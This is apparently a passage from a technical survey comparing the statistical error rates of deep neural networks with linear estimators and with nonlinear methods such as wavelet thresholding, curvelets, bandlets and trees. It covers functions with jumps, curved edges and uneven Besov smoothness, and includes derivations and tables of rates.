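One way to extend these results to images is to keep total variation as the measure of roughness. Sadhanala and colleagues do this for a square grid of n pixels, adding up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels and allowing a total of about √n, which is enough to include ordinary smooth images. The best method then has an error rate of about n^(−1/2), while the worst-case error of the best linear smoother does not shrink as n grows.

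This gap comes from isolated spikes and has little to do with edges. A total variation of √n allows one pixel to stand √n/4 above its four neighbours, since each of the four differences contributes √n/4. The spike's squared height, averaged over the image's n pixels, is 1/16 for any n. A linear smoother's weights are fixed before the spike's location is known, so it can preserve the spike only by leaving every pixel almost unsmoothed, which also leaves the noise in the image.

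The difference is smaller on real photographs. On a standard test picture of a cameraman, total variation denoising, a nonlinear method, had about 35% less squared error than a linear smoother when both were tuned as well as possible. A theorem about edges needs a class of functions that allows sharp boundaries but not isolated spikes, such as piecewise smooth functions.

### The published bound in D dimensions

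Imaizumi and Fukumizu prove that no linear estimator can beat an error rate of n^(−α/(2α+D−1)) on piecewise smooth functions when α and β are at least 1. They adapt the proof from Korostelev and Tsybakov's book on image reconstruction.

The calculation uses a horizontal boundary with small bumps on it, its base divided into cells of width w. In each cell, an α-smooth boundary can have a bump of height about w^α, which fills a region of volume v = w^(α+D−1). To reproduce a bump, a linear estimator has to concentrate its weights on the roughly nv examples inside that region, and averaging nv outputs leaves a noise variance of about 1/(nv). Because the boundary could be at any height and the weights don't depend on the outputs, an estimator that can reproduce the bumps has this noise variance throughout the cube. An estimator that misses the bumps has an error of about w^α, their total volume.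 The two errors are equal when w^(2α+D−1) = 1/n, and their common value is n^(−α/(2α+D−1)).

Setting this bound against the network's rate gives a condition for networks to win:

α < 2β(D−1)/(D−2β).

Imaizumi and Fukumizu plot this condition for D = 5 as a phase diagram, with α on one axis and β on the other. At β = 1, networks have the faster rate if α is below about 2.7. The formula gives a threshold for α only when β is below D/2, because its denominator is otherwise zero or negative. When β is at least D/2, the linear bound is slower than the network's rate for every α. In two dimensions D/2 is 1, so under the published bound networks have the faster rate for all α and β of at least 1. The diagram contains a region where they don't only in three or more dimensions.

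The formal corollary in the same paper has a stricter condition, α < 2β(D−1)/D, which is the earlier condition for the boundaries to determine the network's error rate. With D = 5 and β = 1 it requires α < 1.6, and in two dimensions it excludes α = β = 2. The comparison of rates doesn't need this restriction, so the bound supports the wider condition.

### Testing the phase diagram

The diagram's caption makes a stronger claim, that outside the winning region "the DNN and the linear estimator have the same minimax rate". A lower bound cannot show this. With D = 5, α = 4 and β = 1, the network's rate is n^(−2/7), which is also the minimax rate. The published lower bound for linear estimators is n^(−1/3), which is faster than any method can achieve, so it puts no useful limit on them. Proving a tie would require a linear estimator that reaches n^(−2/7), and the paper does not contain one.

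The bound may also understate the error of linear estimators, because all the boundaries in its proof are nearly horizontal. When α is above 1, the bumps are wide and thin, and an estimator could match them by averaging over windows of a similar shape. But such windows would badly blur a vertical edge, so no single window shape works well when edges can run at any angle.

The following derivation makes this precise using only targets with flat edges, which equal 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other. The plane and the constants 0 and 1 are smooth to every order, so these half-space functions belong to the piecewise smooth class for every α and β. Any lower bound for them therefore holds across the whole diagram.

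Choose the plane at random, with all positions and angles equally likely among those that come near the cube, and toss a coin to decide which side is 1. Two points x and y get different values when the plane passes between them, which happens with a probability proportional to their distance. The covariance between the two values is therefore

1/4 − c|x − y|

for some constant c. As in one dimension, this covariance is all that matters for the average error of a linear estimator.

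The next step is to split the random function into waves of different frequencies. Each frequency is a vector k, whose length |k| measures how rapidly the wave oscillates and whose direction is the direction in which it does so. A single flat edge has energy of about |k|^(−2) at frequency length |k|, all of it in the direction perpendicular to the edge. A random angle spreads this energy over all directions, and the number of frequencies of length about |k| grows like |k|^(D−1). Each frequency therefore gets an energy of about

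|k|^(−2) / |k|^(D−1) = |k|^(−(D+1)).

At each frequency, a linear estimator can either ignore the wave, and lose its energy, or estimate it, and take on noise of about 1/n. Up to constant factors, the total error is

Σ min(|k|^(−(D+1)), 1/n), summed over all frequencies k.

The two terms are equal at |k| = K = n^(1/(D+1)). About K^D frequencies are shorter than this, and they contribute K^D/n = n^(−1/(D+1)). The longer ones contribute about 1/K, which is also n^(−1/(D+1)). The error rate of a linear estimator is therefore no better than

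n^(−1/(D+1)).

The least elementary step is the assumption that the energies on a cube decay like those on unbounded space. This is standard for such a covariance, but a complete argument would have to prove it.

A moving average reaches this rate. A window of side b blurs the edges over a strip of volume about b, which adds a squared error of about b, and noise adds about 1/(nb^D). These two errors are equal at b = n^(−1/(D+1)), where each is about n^(−1/(D+1)). Inside the smooth pieces, the window adds a squared error of only about b² when β is at least 1. So n^(−1/(D+1)) should be the linear minimax rate for all α and β of at least 1, however smooth the pieces or boundaries are.

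### A different phase diagram

Networks then converge faster everywhere in the diagram. The exponent for the smooth pieces, 2β/(2β+D), exceeds 1/(D+1) whenever β > 1/2. The exponent for the boundaries, α/(α+D−1), exceeds the same value whenever α > (D−1)/D. Both conditions hold if α and β are at least 1.

For a million examples, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| | Network | Published linear bound | Linear bound from flat edges |
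|---|---|---|---|
| D = 2, α = β = 2 | n^(−2/3) = 0.0001 | n^(−2/5) = 0.004 | n^(−1/3) = 0.01 |
| D = 5, α = 4, β = 1 | n^(−2/7) = 0.019 | n^(−1/3) = 0.01 | n^(−1/6) = 0.1 |
| D = 100, α = β = 2 | n^(−2/101) = 0.76 | n^(−2/103) = 0.76 | n^(−1/101) = 0.87 |

In the two-dimensional case, cutting the error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data with the network and 1,000 times as much with the best linear method. The published bound only implies that the linear method needs at least 316 times as much data.

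The calculation also changes how to interpret the diagram. Imaizumi and Fukumizu conclude that networks are superior when boundaries are complicated, meaning that α is small. But if the linear rate is fixed at n^(−1/(D+1)), smoother boundaries widen the gap, because only networks exploit the extra smoothness. The gap is smallest at α = 1. In 100 dimensions it nearly vanishes there, with rates of n^(−1/100) for the network and n^(−1/101) for the linear method. This fits a remark elsewhere in the same paper that linear estimators cannot adapt to higher-order smoothness of the boundary. The paper's own lower bound, which improves as α grows, does not rule out such adaptation.

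In high dimensions, the network's advantage over linear methods is small in absolute terms. With D = 100 and α = β = 2, increasing the number of examples from a thousand to a million reduces the error by about 7% for the linear method and 13% for the network.

### Checks against other results

The new bound agrees with the published one in two cases where it should. When α = 1, bumps on an edge are as tall as they are wide, so thin windows have no advantage, and both formulas give n^(−1/(D+1)). In one dimension, both give n^(−1/2).

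Research on shallow networks leads to the same error rate. In *A spectral-based analysis of the separation between two-layer neural networks*, Wu and Long (2021) study how well weighted sums of m fixed functions can approximate a single neuron. A half-space function is a neuron with a step activation. For such neurons, they report a result by Andrew Barron that the worst-case squared error is at least of order m^(−1/D). Summing the energies |k|^(−(D+1)) beyond the m strongest frequencies gives the same power of m. Fitting m coefficients to noisy data adds an error of about m/n. The total, m^(−1/D) + m/n, is smallest at m = n^(D/(D+1)), where it is again about n^(−1/(D+1)).

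Wu and Long obtain their bounds from a lemma much like the calculation above. In that lemma, the average error of the best m fixed functions equals the sum of the covariance's energies beyond the m-th. They note that Siegel and Xu found the same decay rates at about the same time by a different technique. Siegel and Xu's *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths* (2021) proves sharp limits on approximation by fixed functions for several activations, including sigmoid-like ones. These theorems are about approximation, so a regression rate still has to be derived from them.

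Research on image denoising also supports this. *Oracle inequalities and minimax rates for non-local means* (Arias-Castro, Salmon and Willett, 2011) studies images made of smooth regions with jumps between them, and notes that simple linear filtering is essentially optimal if the smoothness β inside the regions is at most 1/2. At β = 1/2, the rate for smooth pieces, n^(−2β/(2β+D)), equals n^(−1/(D+1)). Below that value, the pieces are so rough that blurred edges are not the main source of error.

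The results on single neurons also indicate that a target can be hard for a kernel method without having a jump, but not if it is a smooth, gently varying neuron. For ReLU neurons, which have a kink but no jump, the bound in Wu and Long still gets worse with dimension, though the exponent is three times as large as for steps. For smooth activations, if the weights feeding into the neurons have a total size of at most 1, then m fixed functions achieve a squared error of at most D/m, so networks have no significant advantage. The advantage returns when those weights grow like a power of D, which makes the neurons steep.

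### Choosing the bandwidth by cross-validation

Imaizumi and Fukumizu reply on cross-validation that an oracle with the ideal setting does at least as well and is usually linear. Their argument has a gap because the ideal setting may differ from one target function to another.

For some methods, this gap invalidates the argument. For example, one rule splits the line at a point s and predicts the average output on each side. For any fixed s, this is a linear estimator. If the target has one jump, at t, the oracle choice is s = t, which gives an error of about 2σ²/n. Choosing s by cross-validation gives nearly the same error, well below the n^(−1/2) limit for linear estimators.

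The conclusion still holds, however, when choosing a bandwidth. The moving average's error on one jump, b/12 + σ²/(nb), does not depend on where the jump is, so the ideal bandwidth is the same for every target, except when the jump is very close to an end, and the oracle is a single linear rule. In D dimensions, a round window blurs a flat edge by the same amount at every angle. Whatever bandwidth cross-validation picks, the error for a jump across a plane through the middle of the cube is at least of order n^(−1/(D+1)). The same should hold for kernel ridge regression with a kernel that depends only on distance, because λ and the kernel's width also control the blur equally in all directions.

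More flexible tuning can lower a kernel method's error. With a separate bandwidth for each input variable, the method can use thin windows along an edge parallel to an axis, but not along a diagonal one. It could also use a separate bandwidth at every point, large in the middle of a region and small near an edge. In two dimensions, ideal local bandwidths would give an error of about n^(−1/2), between the linear rate of n^(−1/3) and the network's n^(−2/3) for α = β = 2. Very close to an edge, a round window that doesn't cross it contains too few examples to average out the noise. Arias-Castro and colleagues also conclude that bias near the jumps fundamentally limits kernel methods with variable bandwidths.

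## Functions whose smoothness varies from place to place

A target function without jumps can still be hard for linear estimators if it is much rougher in some places than in others, like a recording that is nearly silent except for a few bursts of crackle. Besov spaces are the standard way to describe such functions. Suzuki (2018), in *Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning*, proved that deep networks reach the minimax rate in these spaces.

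### Measuring uneven smoothness with wavelets

A wavelet is a short wiggle confined to one interval. The simplest, the Haar wavelet, is negative on the left half of its interval, positive by the same amount on the right half, and zero elsewhere. Level j divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 2^j equal intervals and puts one wavelet on each, with height 2^(j/2) so that its square integrates to 1. Every square-integrable function on the interval from 0 to 1 is a constant plus a weighted sum of these wavelets. Each weight, called a wavelet coefficient, measures how much the function's average changes between the two halves of that wavelet's interval. The mean squared difference between two functions equals the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients, so estimating a function well means estimating its coefficients well.

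At level 10, the straight line f(x) = x has 1,024 coefficients of about 0.000008 each. A step from 0 to 1 has only one non-zero coefficient at that level, on the interval that contains the jump, and it can be as large as 0.016.

A Besov space has three parameters, s, p and q. To compute the norm, first measure the size of each level as

(Σ |coefficient|^p)^(1/p), summed over the level.

A function has smoothness s if the size of level j, multiplied by 2^(j(s + 1/2 − 1/p)), stays bounded as j grows. The parameter q sets how the levels combine, which affects borderline cases but not the error rates below. When s is large, the wavelets have to be smooth. These wavelets overlap, so a jump affects a few coefficients per level instead of one, but the scaling is the same.

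For the line, p makes no difference, because all the coefficients in a level are equal. For the step, the size of level j is about 2^(−j/2) for every p, so s can be as high as 1/p. This limit is 1/2 at p = 2 (the Sobolev smoothness of a step), 1 at p = 1, and 2 at p = 1/2. So s is a kind of average smoothness, and when p is small, a function can have a high s despite a few large coefficients.

With p = q = ∞ and a non-integer s, the Besov space is the Hölder space of smoothness s, and with p = q = 2 it is the Sobolev space of smoothness s. The space of functions of bounded variation contains the Besov space with s = p = q = 1 and is contained in the one with s = p = 1 and q = ∞.

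### The rates for networks and linear estimators

Suzuki's theorem covers all positive p and q, including ∞, and all s above D(1/p − 1/2), or above 0 if p is at least 2. If the target has a Besov norm of at most 1 and a known bound on its values, the network with the lowest training error has an error of n^(−2s/(2s+D)), up to a factor of (log n)². No method has a better exponent. The proof builds the target from N smooth bumps made of polynomial pieces, each of which a small ReLU network can approximate. The network can put narrow bumps where the target is rough and wide ones elsewhere.

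For linear estimators in one dimension, Donoho and Johnstone (1998), in *Minimax Estimation via Wavelet Shrinkage*, found the best rate when p is below 2:

n^(−2γ/(2γ+1)), where γ = s + 1/2 − 1/p.

This holds for 1 ≤ p < 2, 1 ≤ q ≤ ∞ and s > 1/p, and also for s = p = q = 1. Donoho and Johnstone assumed evenly spaced inputs. For inputs drawn at random, Suzuki also credits the lower bound to *Wavelet threshold estimation of a regression function with random design* (Zhang, Wong and Zheng, 2002).

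Both exponents follow from counting coefficients. A Besov norm of 1 allows one coefficient as large as 2^(−jγ) at level j, in any of the 2^j positions. The data give each coefficient with a noise variance of about 1/n. A linear estimator cannot use the outputs to find the large coefficient, so it has to treat all the coefficients at a level alike. Dropping the level can add 2^(−2jγ) to the squared error, and keeping it adds 2^j/n from noise. These two errors are equal when 2^j = n^(1/(2γ+1)), which gives the linear rate.

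A nonlinear estimator can keep only the coefficients larger than the noise, which is about n^(−1/2). The norm allows at most 2^(−jγp)·n^(p/2) of these at level j, which has only 2^j coefficients. The two counts are equal when 2^j = n^(1/(2s+1)), and at finer levels the maximum number of large coefficients falls. The noise in the kept coefficients therefore adds up to about n^(−2s/(2s+1)), and dropping the small ones adds about as much error.

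When smoothness is measured with p = 2, these targets are only guaranteed a smoothness of γ. The linear rate is the usual rate for functions of that smoothness, so a linear estimator does not benefit from the roughness being confined to a few places.

| D = 1 | Minimax rate | Linear rate | Errors at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1, p = 1 | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1/2) | 0.0001 and 0.001 |
| s = 1, p = 3/2 | n^(−2/3) | n^(−5/8) | 0.0001 and 0.00018 |
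| s = 2, p = 1 | n^(−4/5) | n^(−3/4) | 0.000016 and 0.000032 |

With q = 1, the first row describes sums of bell-shaped bumps of any width and position, whose heights add up to a limited total. Donoho and Johnstone suggest such sums as a model of scientific spectra, whose lines have unknown positions, widths and heights. Both rates are the same as those for functions of bounded variation.

The last row includes functions whose slope has bounded variation, so they can have kinks but not jumps. *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) shows that one hidden layer is enough to beat linear methods in this case. The cubic smoothing spline, a standard kernel method, achieves the best rate of any linear method, and its error at a million examples is only about twice the minimax error.

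The logarithms matter when the gap is this small. With all constants set to 1, Suzuki's bound for networks drops below the linear rate only at about 10^20 examples in the first row and 10^93 in the last. The shallow-network result suggests that the deep construction is wasteful in one dimension, but Suzuki's theorem alone does not guarantee an advantage at any realistic sample size.

### Are jumps necessary?

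Suzuki uses these results to dispute the explanation by Imaizumi and Fukumizu. In one dimension, every function with s > 1/p is continuous, yet linear estimators still fall behind when p < 2. Non-smoothness is therefore not necessary for an advantage. (Imaizumi and Fukumizu give the threshold as p < 1 when they describe this work, but it is p < 2.)

The objection is correct, but the gap shrinks quickly as the targets get smoother. With p = 1, the exponents differ by 1/(2s(2s+1)), which is 1/6 at s = 1, 1/20 at s = 2 and 1/42 at s = 3. The advantage is large only for functions that have jumps or come arbitrarily close to having them.

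Besov balls with p and q of at least 1 are convex, as is the class of functions of bounded variation, so Suzuki's explanation that the class of targets is not convex does not apply to them. The relevant set is the quadratic hull, which Suzuki also mentions and which is formed by averaging the squares of the coefficients instead of the coefficients themselves. For example, a class of targets with two coefficients whose absolute values add up to at most 1 contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). Averaging their squares gives (1/2, 1/2), which corresponds to the coefficients (0.71, 0.71). These add up to 1.41, so they lie outside the class. If a linear estimator shrinks each coefficient by a fixed factor, its expected squared error depends on the true coefficients only through their squares. It therefore does at least as well on (0.71, 0.71) as on the worse of (1, 0) and (0, 1), even though (0.71, 0.71)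 is never the target.

### Smoothness that differs by direction

Roughness can also be confined to certain directions. The label of a photograph, for example, should hardly change when the picture shifts slightly, but other changes to the pixels may matter a lot. Suzuki and Nitanda (2019), in *Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness*, allow a separate smoothness sᵢ for each input and combine them into a single number s̄:

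1/s̄ = 1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s_D.

Networks reach an error of n^(−2s̄/(2s̄+1)), up to a factor of (log n)³, if s̄ exceeds both 0 and 1/p − 1/2. If D = 100 and every sᵢ is 1, then s̄ = 0.01 and the error at a million examples is about 0.76, ignoring constants and logarithms. If 98 of the sᵢ are 1,000 instead, s̄ is about 0.48 and the error is about 0.001. This is nearly the rate for a problem with two inputs.

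This does not by itself favour networks. For uniformly distributed inputs, 1 ≤ p, q ≤ ∞ and s̄ > 1/p, Suzuki and Nitanda prove that linear estimators cannot beat

n^(−(2s̄−v)/(2s̄+1−v)), where v = 2/p − 1 if p < 2 and v = 0 otherwise.

When p is at least 2, this matches the network's rate. A kernel with a separate width for each input variable can also exploit directions in which the target is smooth, provided they line up with the input axes.

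A larger gap appears when the directions are unknown. Suzuki and Nitanda consider targets of the form h(Ax + b), where A is an unknown matrix and h has the Besov smoothness. If Ax + b is a single number, p = 1 and s > 1, the network's rate is n^(−2s/(2s+1)) in any dimension. Their lower bound for linear estimators is n^(−(2s+D)/(2s+2D)), which approaches n^(−1/2) as D grows. With s = 2, D = 100 and a million examples, the network's rate is 0.000016 and the lower bound for linear estimators is 0.0009.

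The linear bound probably puts the error of linear methods far too low. With s = 2 and q = ∞, this class contains single ReLU neurons. The frequency calculation for flat edges also applies to their kinks, with energies of |k|^(−(D+3)), and gives a linear rate no better than n^(−3/(D+3)), or about 0.67 in this example. Most of the resulting advantage over linear methods comes from finding the right direction, so it is evidence about composition more than about uneven smoothness.

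Suzuki also studies mixed smoothness, which limits how fast a function can vary in several inputs at once. With two inputs and s = 2, ordinary smoothness controls derivatives up to total order 2, while mixed smoothness also controls the fourth-order derivative taken twice in each input. Sums and products of one-variable functions satisfy this condition. When s is greater than both 0 and 1/p − 1/2, the network's error is n^(−2s/(2s+1)) times a power of log n, so the exponent of n no longer depends on D.

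However, the power of log n does depend on D. In the most favourable case it is 2(D−1)s/(2s+1) + 2. With D = 10, s = 2 and a million examples, the logarithms multiply the error bound by more than 100 million, which makes it useless. Suzuki gives a second bound for this case, n^(−2s/(2s+1+log₂e)) times (log n)², in which neither exponent depends on D. With the constant set to 1, this bound is about 0.04 in the same example. Again, a comparison with linear estimators needs p < 2, and the lower bound Suzuki cites for them is for D = 1.

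### Targets with few large coefficients

Hayakawa and Suzuki describe uneven functions more directly, by limiting how many large wavelet coefficients they have. Sort the coefficients by absolute value, and let |a|₍ᵢ₎ be the i-th largest. The weak ℓ^p norm is

the largest value of i^(1/p) · |a|₍ᵢ₎ over all i.

If this norm is at most 1, the i-th largest coefficient is at most i^(−1/p). With p = 1/2, for example, the tenth largest is at most 0.01. The large coefficients can be anywhere, and the wavelet can have jumps.

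Keeping the N largest wavelet coefficients leaves a squared error of about N^(−2a), where a = 1/p − 1/2, which is positive for p < 2. Estimating those coefficients from n samples adds about N/n to the squared error. The two terms balance at about n^(−2a/(2a+1)), or n^(−3/4) for p = 1/2. Hayakawa and Suzuki prove that networks reach this rate up to a factor of (log n)³ if the target has a known bound and a small network can approximate the wavelet.

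The weak norm doesn't force coefficients to shrink at finer levels, so a large one could occur at any scale. To prevent this, Hayakawa and Suzuki also require the squared coefficients from level m onwards to add up to at most a constant times 2^(−τm), for some τ > 0 (β in their notation). In one dimension, they show that no linear estimator can then converge faster than n^(−τ/(1+τ)). This rate becomes arbitrarily slow as τ approaches 0, even with p fixed. They conclude that networks' advantage could be arbitrarily large, but acknowledge that they have no upper bound for networks in this range. Their network theorem needs bounded targets, and the other conditions guarantee boundedness only when τ > 1.

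The missing bound matters because every method's error falls slowly when τ is small. Suppose the target is a single Haar wavelet on an interval of length about 1/n, with a squared coefficient of about n^(−τ), which the class allows. With a probability of about 37%, no training input falls inside the interval, and then no method can determine whether the wavelet is present or what its sign is. The worst-case error of any method is therefore at least of order n^(−τ). At τ = 0.1 and a million examples, n^(−τ) is 0.25, while the linear bound is 0.28. A simple linear estimator, which estimates all the coefficients up to a well-chosen level and drops the rest, matches the linear bound. As τ approaches 0, the gap between the exponents closes instead of growing.

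For bounded targets, if the available wavelets include the Haar wavelet and can be shifted and stretched, the class contains functions with a single jump, so the error of linear estimators cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/2). The error of networks shrinks faster than this when p < 1. At p = 1/2 and a million examples, leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is 0.00003 for networks and at best 0.001 for linear estimators.

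Sharing parameters makes the result apply to more wavelets. The network in the proof adds up N shifted and stretched copies of one wavelet, and an ordinary network needs separate weights for each copy. If the copies share a subnetwork, each needs only its own position, scale and height. With 100 copies of a 1,000-weight subnetwork in one dimension, sharing reduces the number of weights from about 100,000 to about 1,300. Sharing doesn't change the error rate, but it allows the subnetwork to have about as many weights as there are copies, which is enough to approximate smooth wavelets that have no simple formula. Convolutional networks also share weights across positions, but Hayakawa and Suzuki note that some of their arguments do not apply directly to these networks.

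### Points and curved edges

Imaizumi and Fukumizu object that Besov spaces poorly describe functions with jumps along smooth surfaces, because wavelets represent such functions inefficiently. A jump in a function of one variable affects only a few wavelets per level, as does an isolated spike in an image. But an edge that runs across an image crosses about 2^j of the 4^j squares at level j. At level 10, about a thousand squares therefore have sizable coefficients.

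For a picture with an edge, such as a skyline, keeping the N largest wavelet coefficients leaves a squared error of about 1/N, however smooth the edge is. Wavelets are therefore about as inefficient here as covering the edge with small tiles.

Suzuki's theorem has the same weakness. An edge has Besov smoothness s = 1/p in any dimension, because shifting the picture slightly changes it only in a thin strip. In one dimension, the theorem allows any p, so lowering p raises s without limit and the rate approaches 1/n. In two dimensions, the requirement s > 2(1/p − 1/2) rules out p ≤ 1 for an edge, so s stays below 1 and the rate approaches but never reaches n^(−1/2). With a million examples, the error is about 0.001, between the 0.0001 from Imaizumi and Fukumizu's theorem with α = β = 2 and the 0.01 of the best linear estimator.

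Piecewise smooth functions, by contrast, have a fixed number of pieces, so the class excludes functions with more and more bumps at ever finer scales. A Besov space can include such functions.

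## Other methods that also handle jumps

Kernel methods with fixed settings estimate functions with jumps poorly because the weights they give to the training outputs depend only on the inputs. Deep networks let the outputs influence those weights, but so do several statistical methods that predate the theorems about networks and jumps. If those methods reach the same error rates, the theorems are evidence for adapting to the outputs, not for deep networks in particular.

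### Wavelet thresholding

Wavelet thresholding is the best-known alternative. For n evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1, it works as follows.

1. Estimate every wavelet coefficient by multiplying each output by the wavelet's value at that input and averaging. Noise gives each estimate a standard deviation of about σ/√n.
2. Set a threshold T just above what noise alone would produce. Among K noise values, the largest is usually below σ√(2 log K / n), so this is a common choice.
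3. Keep the estimates whose absolute value exceeds T and replace all the others with zero.
4. Add up the wavelets, each multiplied by its remaining coefficient.

With a million examples, a million coefficients and σ = 1, the threshold T is about 0.0053. If the target is a step from 0 to 1, each level j has at most one non-zero coefficient, no larger than 2^(−j/2)/2, so at most about 14 of the million exceed T. By a rough calculation, the squared error is about 0.00006, while no linear estimator can guarantee less than 0.0005.

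Only the third step is nonlinear. Suppose T is 0.1 and an estimated coefficient is 0.08, so the method sets it to zero. If we double all the outputs, the estimate becomes 0.16 and the method keeps it. With a linear estimator, doubling the outputs would double the prediction.

Dossal, Le Pennec and Mallat (2008), in *Bandlet Image Estimation with Model Selection*, derive the rule by minimizing the misfit plus a penalty of T² for each coefficient kept. Dropping a coefficient adds its square to the misfit, so the total is smallest when we keep exactly the coefficients whose absolute value exceeds T. We can decide on each coefficient separately, without searching through all possible subsets. Dossal et al. also prove that the error is within a constant factor of the smallest achievable sum of the approximation error and T² times the number of terms kept. To find the error rate, we therefore only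 need to count the wavelets needed to approximate the target.

For functions of one variable, networks have little room to improve on wavelet thresholding. It reaches the minimax rate of n^(−2/3) on functions of bounded variation, a result that Sadhanala and colleagues credit to Donoho and Johnstone. For a function with a single jump, it keeps about log n coefficients, so its error is about 1/n up to logarithmic factors, like the network's.

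### Truncation is not thresholding

In their later paper, Imaizumi and Fukumizu do compare networks with wavelets and curvelets, which are elongated relatives of wavelets. They write in the abstract that "DNNs outperform harmonic analysis based estimators". But the estimators in these theorems keep every coefficient up to some level and drop all the finer ones. The outputs don't affect which coefficients are kept, so both estimators are linear, as Imaizumi and Fukumizu say of the wavelet one. The theorems therefore don't apply to the thresholded versions.

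Truncation would still differ from thresholding if the cut-off level were chosen from the data. A cut-off keeps or drops all the coefficients in a level together, whereas a threshold can keep one and drop the rest.

In two dimensions, truncation removes the benefit of wavelets for edges. Dropping the levels finer than j blurs an edge over a strip about 2^(−j) wide, much as a moving average does, so the rate is again n^(−1/3). The paper's lower bound for truncated wavelets, n^(−1/2), is correct but loose. Its lower bound for truncated curvelets is n^(−1/3).

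### Curved edges in two dimensions

Thresholding does much better. *Recovering Edges in Ill-Posed Inverse Problems* (Candès and Donoho, 2000) compares how well the best m terms of different expansions approximate a picture with a curved edge, where α = β = 2. The squared error is about m^(−1/2) for sine waves, m^(−1) for wavelets and almost m^(−2) for curvelets.

*Digital Curvelet Transform* (Donoho and Duncan, 1999) describes the key property of curvelets, which are needle-shaped, as a width roughly equal to the square of their length. Over a length ℓ, a curve with α = 2 strays from a straight line by about ℓ², so a curvelet of length ℓ and width ℓ² still fits it. About 1/ℓ curvelets cover the whole edge and locate it to within ℓ². Reaching a squared error of 0.0001 therefore takes about 100 curvelets, compared with 10,000 wavelets.

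Estimating m coefficients adds about m/n of noise. Balancing this noise against the approximation error gives the exponents below, which leave out constants and logarithms. An exponent of 1/2 means an error rate of n^(−1/2).

| D = 2 | Exponent, α = β = 2 | Error at n = 1,000,000 | Exponent, α = β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear estimator | 1/3 | 0.01 | 1/3 |
| Thresholded wavelets | 1/2 | 0.001 | 1/2 |
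| Thresholded curvelets | 2/3 | 0.0001 | 2/3 |
| Deep networks | 2/3 | 0.0001 | 4/5 |

At α = β = 2, thresholded curvelets match deep networks. Candès and Donoho prove their error rates for tomography, where each measurement is a noisy integral of the picture along a line, so they don't state the thresholded entries in this form. Reconstructing the picture from such data multiplies the noise variance at frequency k by about |k|. With their noise level set to n^(−1/2), the proved rates are n^(−1/4) for linear methods, n^(−1/3) for thresholded wavelets and almost n^(−2/5) for thresholded curvelets.

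The counting argument reproduces all three rates. For curvelets, 1/ℓ needles of width ℓ² each carry noise of about 1/(nℓ²), which adds up to 1/(nℓ³). This equals the approximation error of ℓ² at ℓ = n^(−1/5), giving a rate of n^(−2/5). Given this agreement, the argument is probably also reliable for ordinary regression, where the noise is easier to handle. Candès and Donoho also report that an edge's Fourier coefficients shrink like |k|^(−3/2), so their squares shrink like |k|^(−3), as in the flat-edge calculation behind the linear exponent of 1/3.

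### Where networks still lead

Curvelets are straight, so they can't take advantage of edge smoothness beyond α = 2. At α = β = 4 and a million examples, the network's rate corresponds to an error of 0.000016, and the curvelet rate to 0.0001.

Other methods also close this gap. Dossal and colleagues explain that Korostelev and Tsybakov had already built an estimator that achieves the minimax rate for images with smooth edges. Using it requires knowing the smoothness in advance and detecting the edges explicitly, which fails if they are blurred.

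Dossal and colleagues avoid both problems with bandlets, which are elongated functions that follow the local direction of an edge. Their method thresholds the coefficients in each of a large collection of bandlet bases, each suited to a different pattern of directions, and picks the basis with the lowest total of misfit and penalties. The resulting estimate is nearly minimax, even when edges are blurred and α is unknown. So in two dimensions, networks have no clear lead in error rate when α = β.

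In higher dimensions, however, networks can do better than thresholded wavelets. A boundary crosses about w^(−(D−1)) cubes of side w, and wavelets of that size leave an error of about w. Adding the error from noise gives thresholded wavelets a rate of n^(−1/D), only slightly better than the linear rate of n^(−1/(D+1)). At D = 5, α = β = 2 and a million examples, the error is about 0.1 for the best linear method, 0.06 for thresholded wavelets and 0.01 for networks. The network's lead depends on smooth boundaries, because at α = 1 its boundary rate is also n^(−1/D) and thresholded wavelets match it in any dimension.

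A higher-dimensional version of curvelets would use flat plates whose width is the square of their length. By the same count, these plates would match networks at α = 2 in any dimension. But the fixed list of plates to choose from soon becomes impossibly long. For plates 0.01 wide in ten dimensions, it would have about 10^20 entries. A network doesn't need a list, because training can move and rotate its units continuously. Its advantage here is more in feasible computation than in error rates, and it depends on training finding good positions.

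### Kernel averages that use the outputs

Even a weighted average of nearby outputs can preserve edges if the weights depend on those outputs. Arias-Castro and colleagues analyse Yaroslavsky's filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of the nearby pixels that have similar brightness. They find the filter nearly optimal when the noise is too weak to make pixels from different regions look similar in brightness, and useless otherwise.

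Suppose the brightness jumps by 1 at an edge, and the filter averages each pixel with those that differ from it by less than 0.5. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1, a pixel on the opposite side of the edge passes this test about 0.02% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1, pixels on the same side pass 28% of the time and pixels on the opposite side pass 22% of the time, so the test barely distinguishes the two sides.

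Non-local means is more robust because it compares small patches around the two pixels instead of the pixels themselves. The average of a 10 × 10 patch has a tenth of the noise of a single pixel, so the two sides of an edge look different even when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Patches that straddle an edge remain a problem. The method can also average repeated patterns, such as stripes on a scarf, which wavelet thresholding doesn't exploit.

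### Trees and locally adaptive splines

A regression tree splits the inputs into two groups by comparing one variable with a cut-off, then splits each group again, and so on. It predicts the average training output in each final group. The cut-offs depend on the training outputs, so the tree's predictions are nonlinear in those outputs. The least-squares fit of one step, whose error on a single jump is about 3σ²/n, is a tree with one split.

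In two dimensions, such a tree has to cover a curved edge with rectangles, much as wavelets do. With the best possible splits, the error is about n^(−1/2). Practical algorithms choose one split at a time and may do worse.

Slanted cuts improve the rate. Dossal and colleagues describe estimators by Donoho and by Shukla and colleagues that repeatedly divide a picture into smaller squares and can cut each final square along a straight line. In a square of side ℓ, the line can follow the edge to within about ℓ^α. These estimators reach the minimax rate up to a logarithmic factor for any α between 1 and 2, without needing α as an input. At α = 2, their rate matches that of curvelets and networks.

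Total variation denoising takes a different approach. In one dimension, it chooses fitted values θᵢ that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − θᵢ)² + λ Σ |θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ|.

The absolute values preserve jumps. A rise from 0 to 1 adds λ to the penalty whether it happens in one step or in a hundred. If we squared the differences instead, a single jump would add λ and a hundred equal steps only 0.01λ, so the squared version, which is a linear estimator, would tend to blur jumps.

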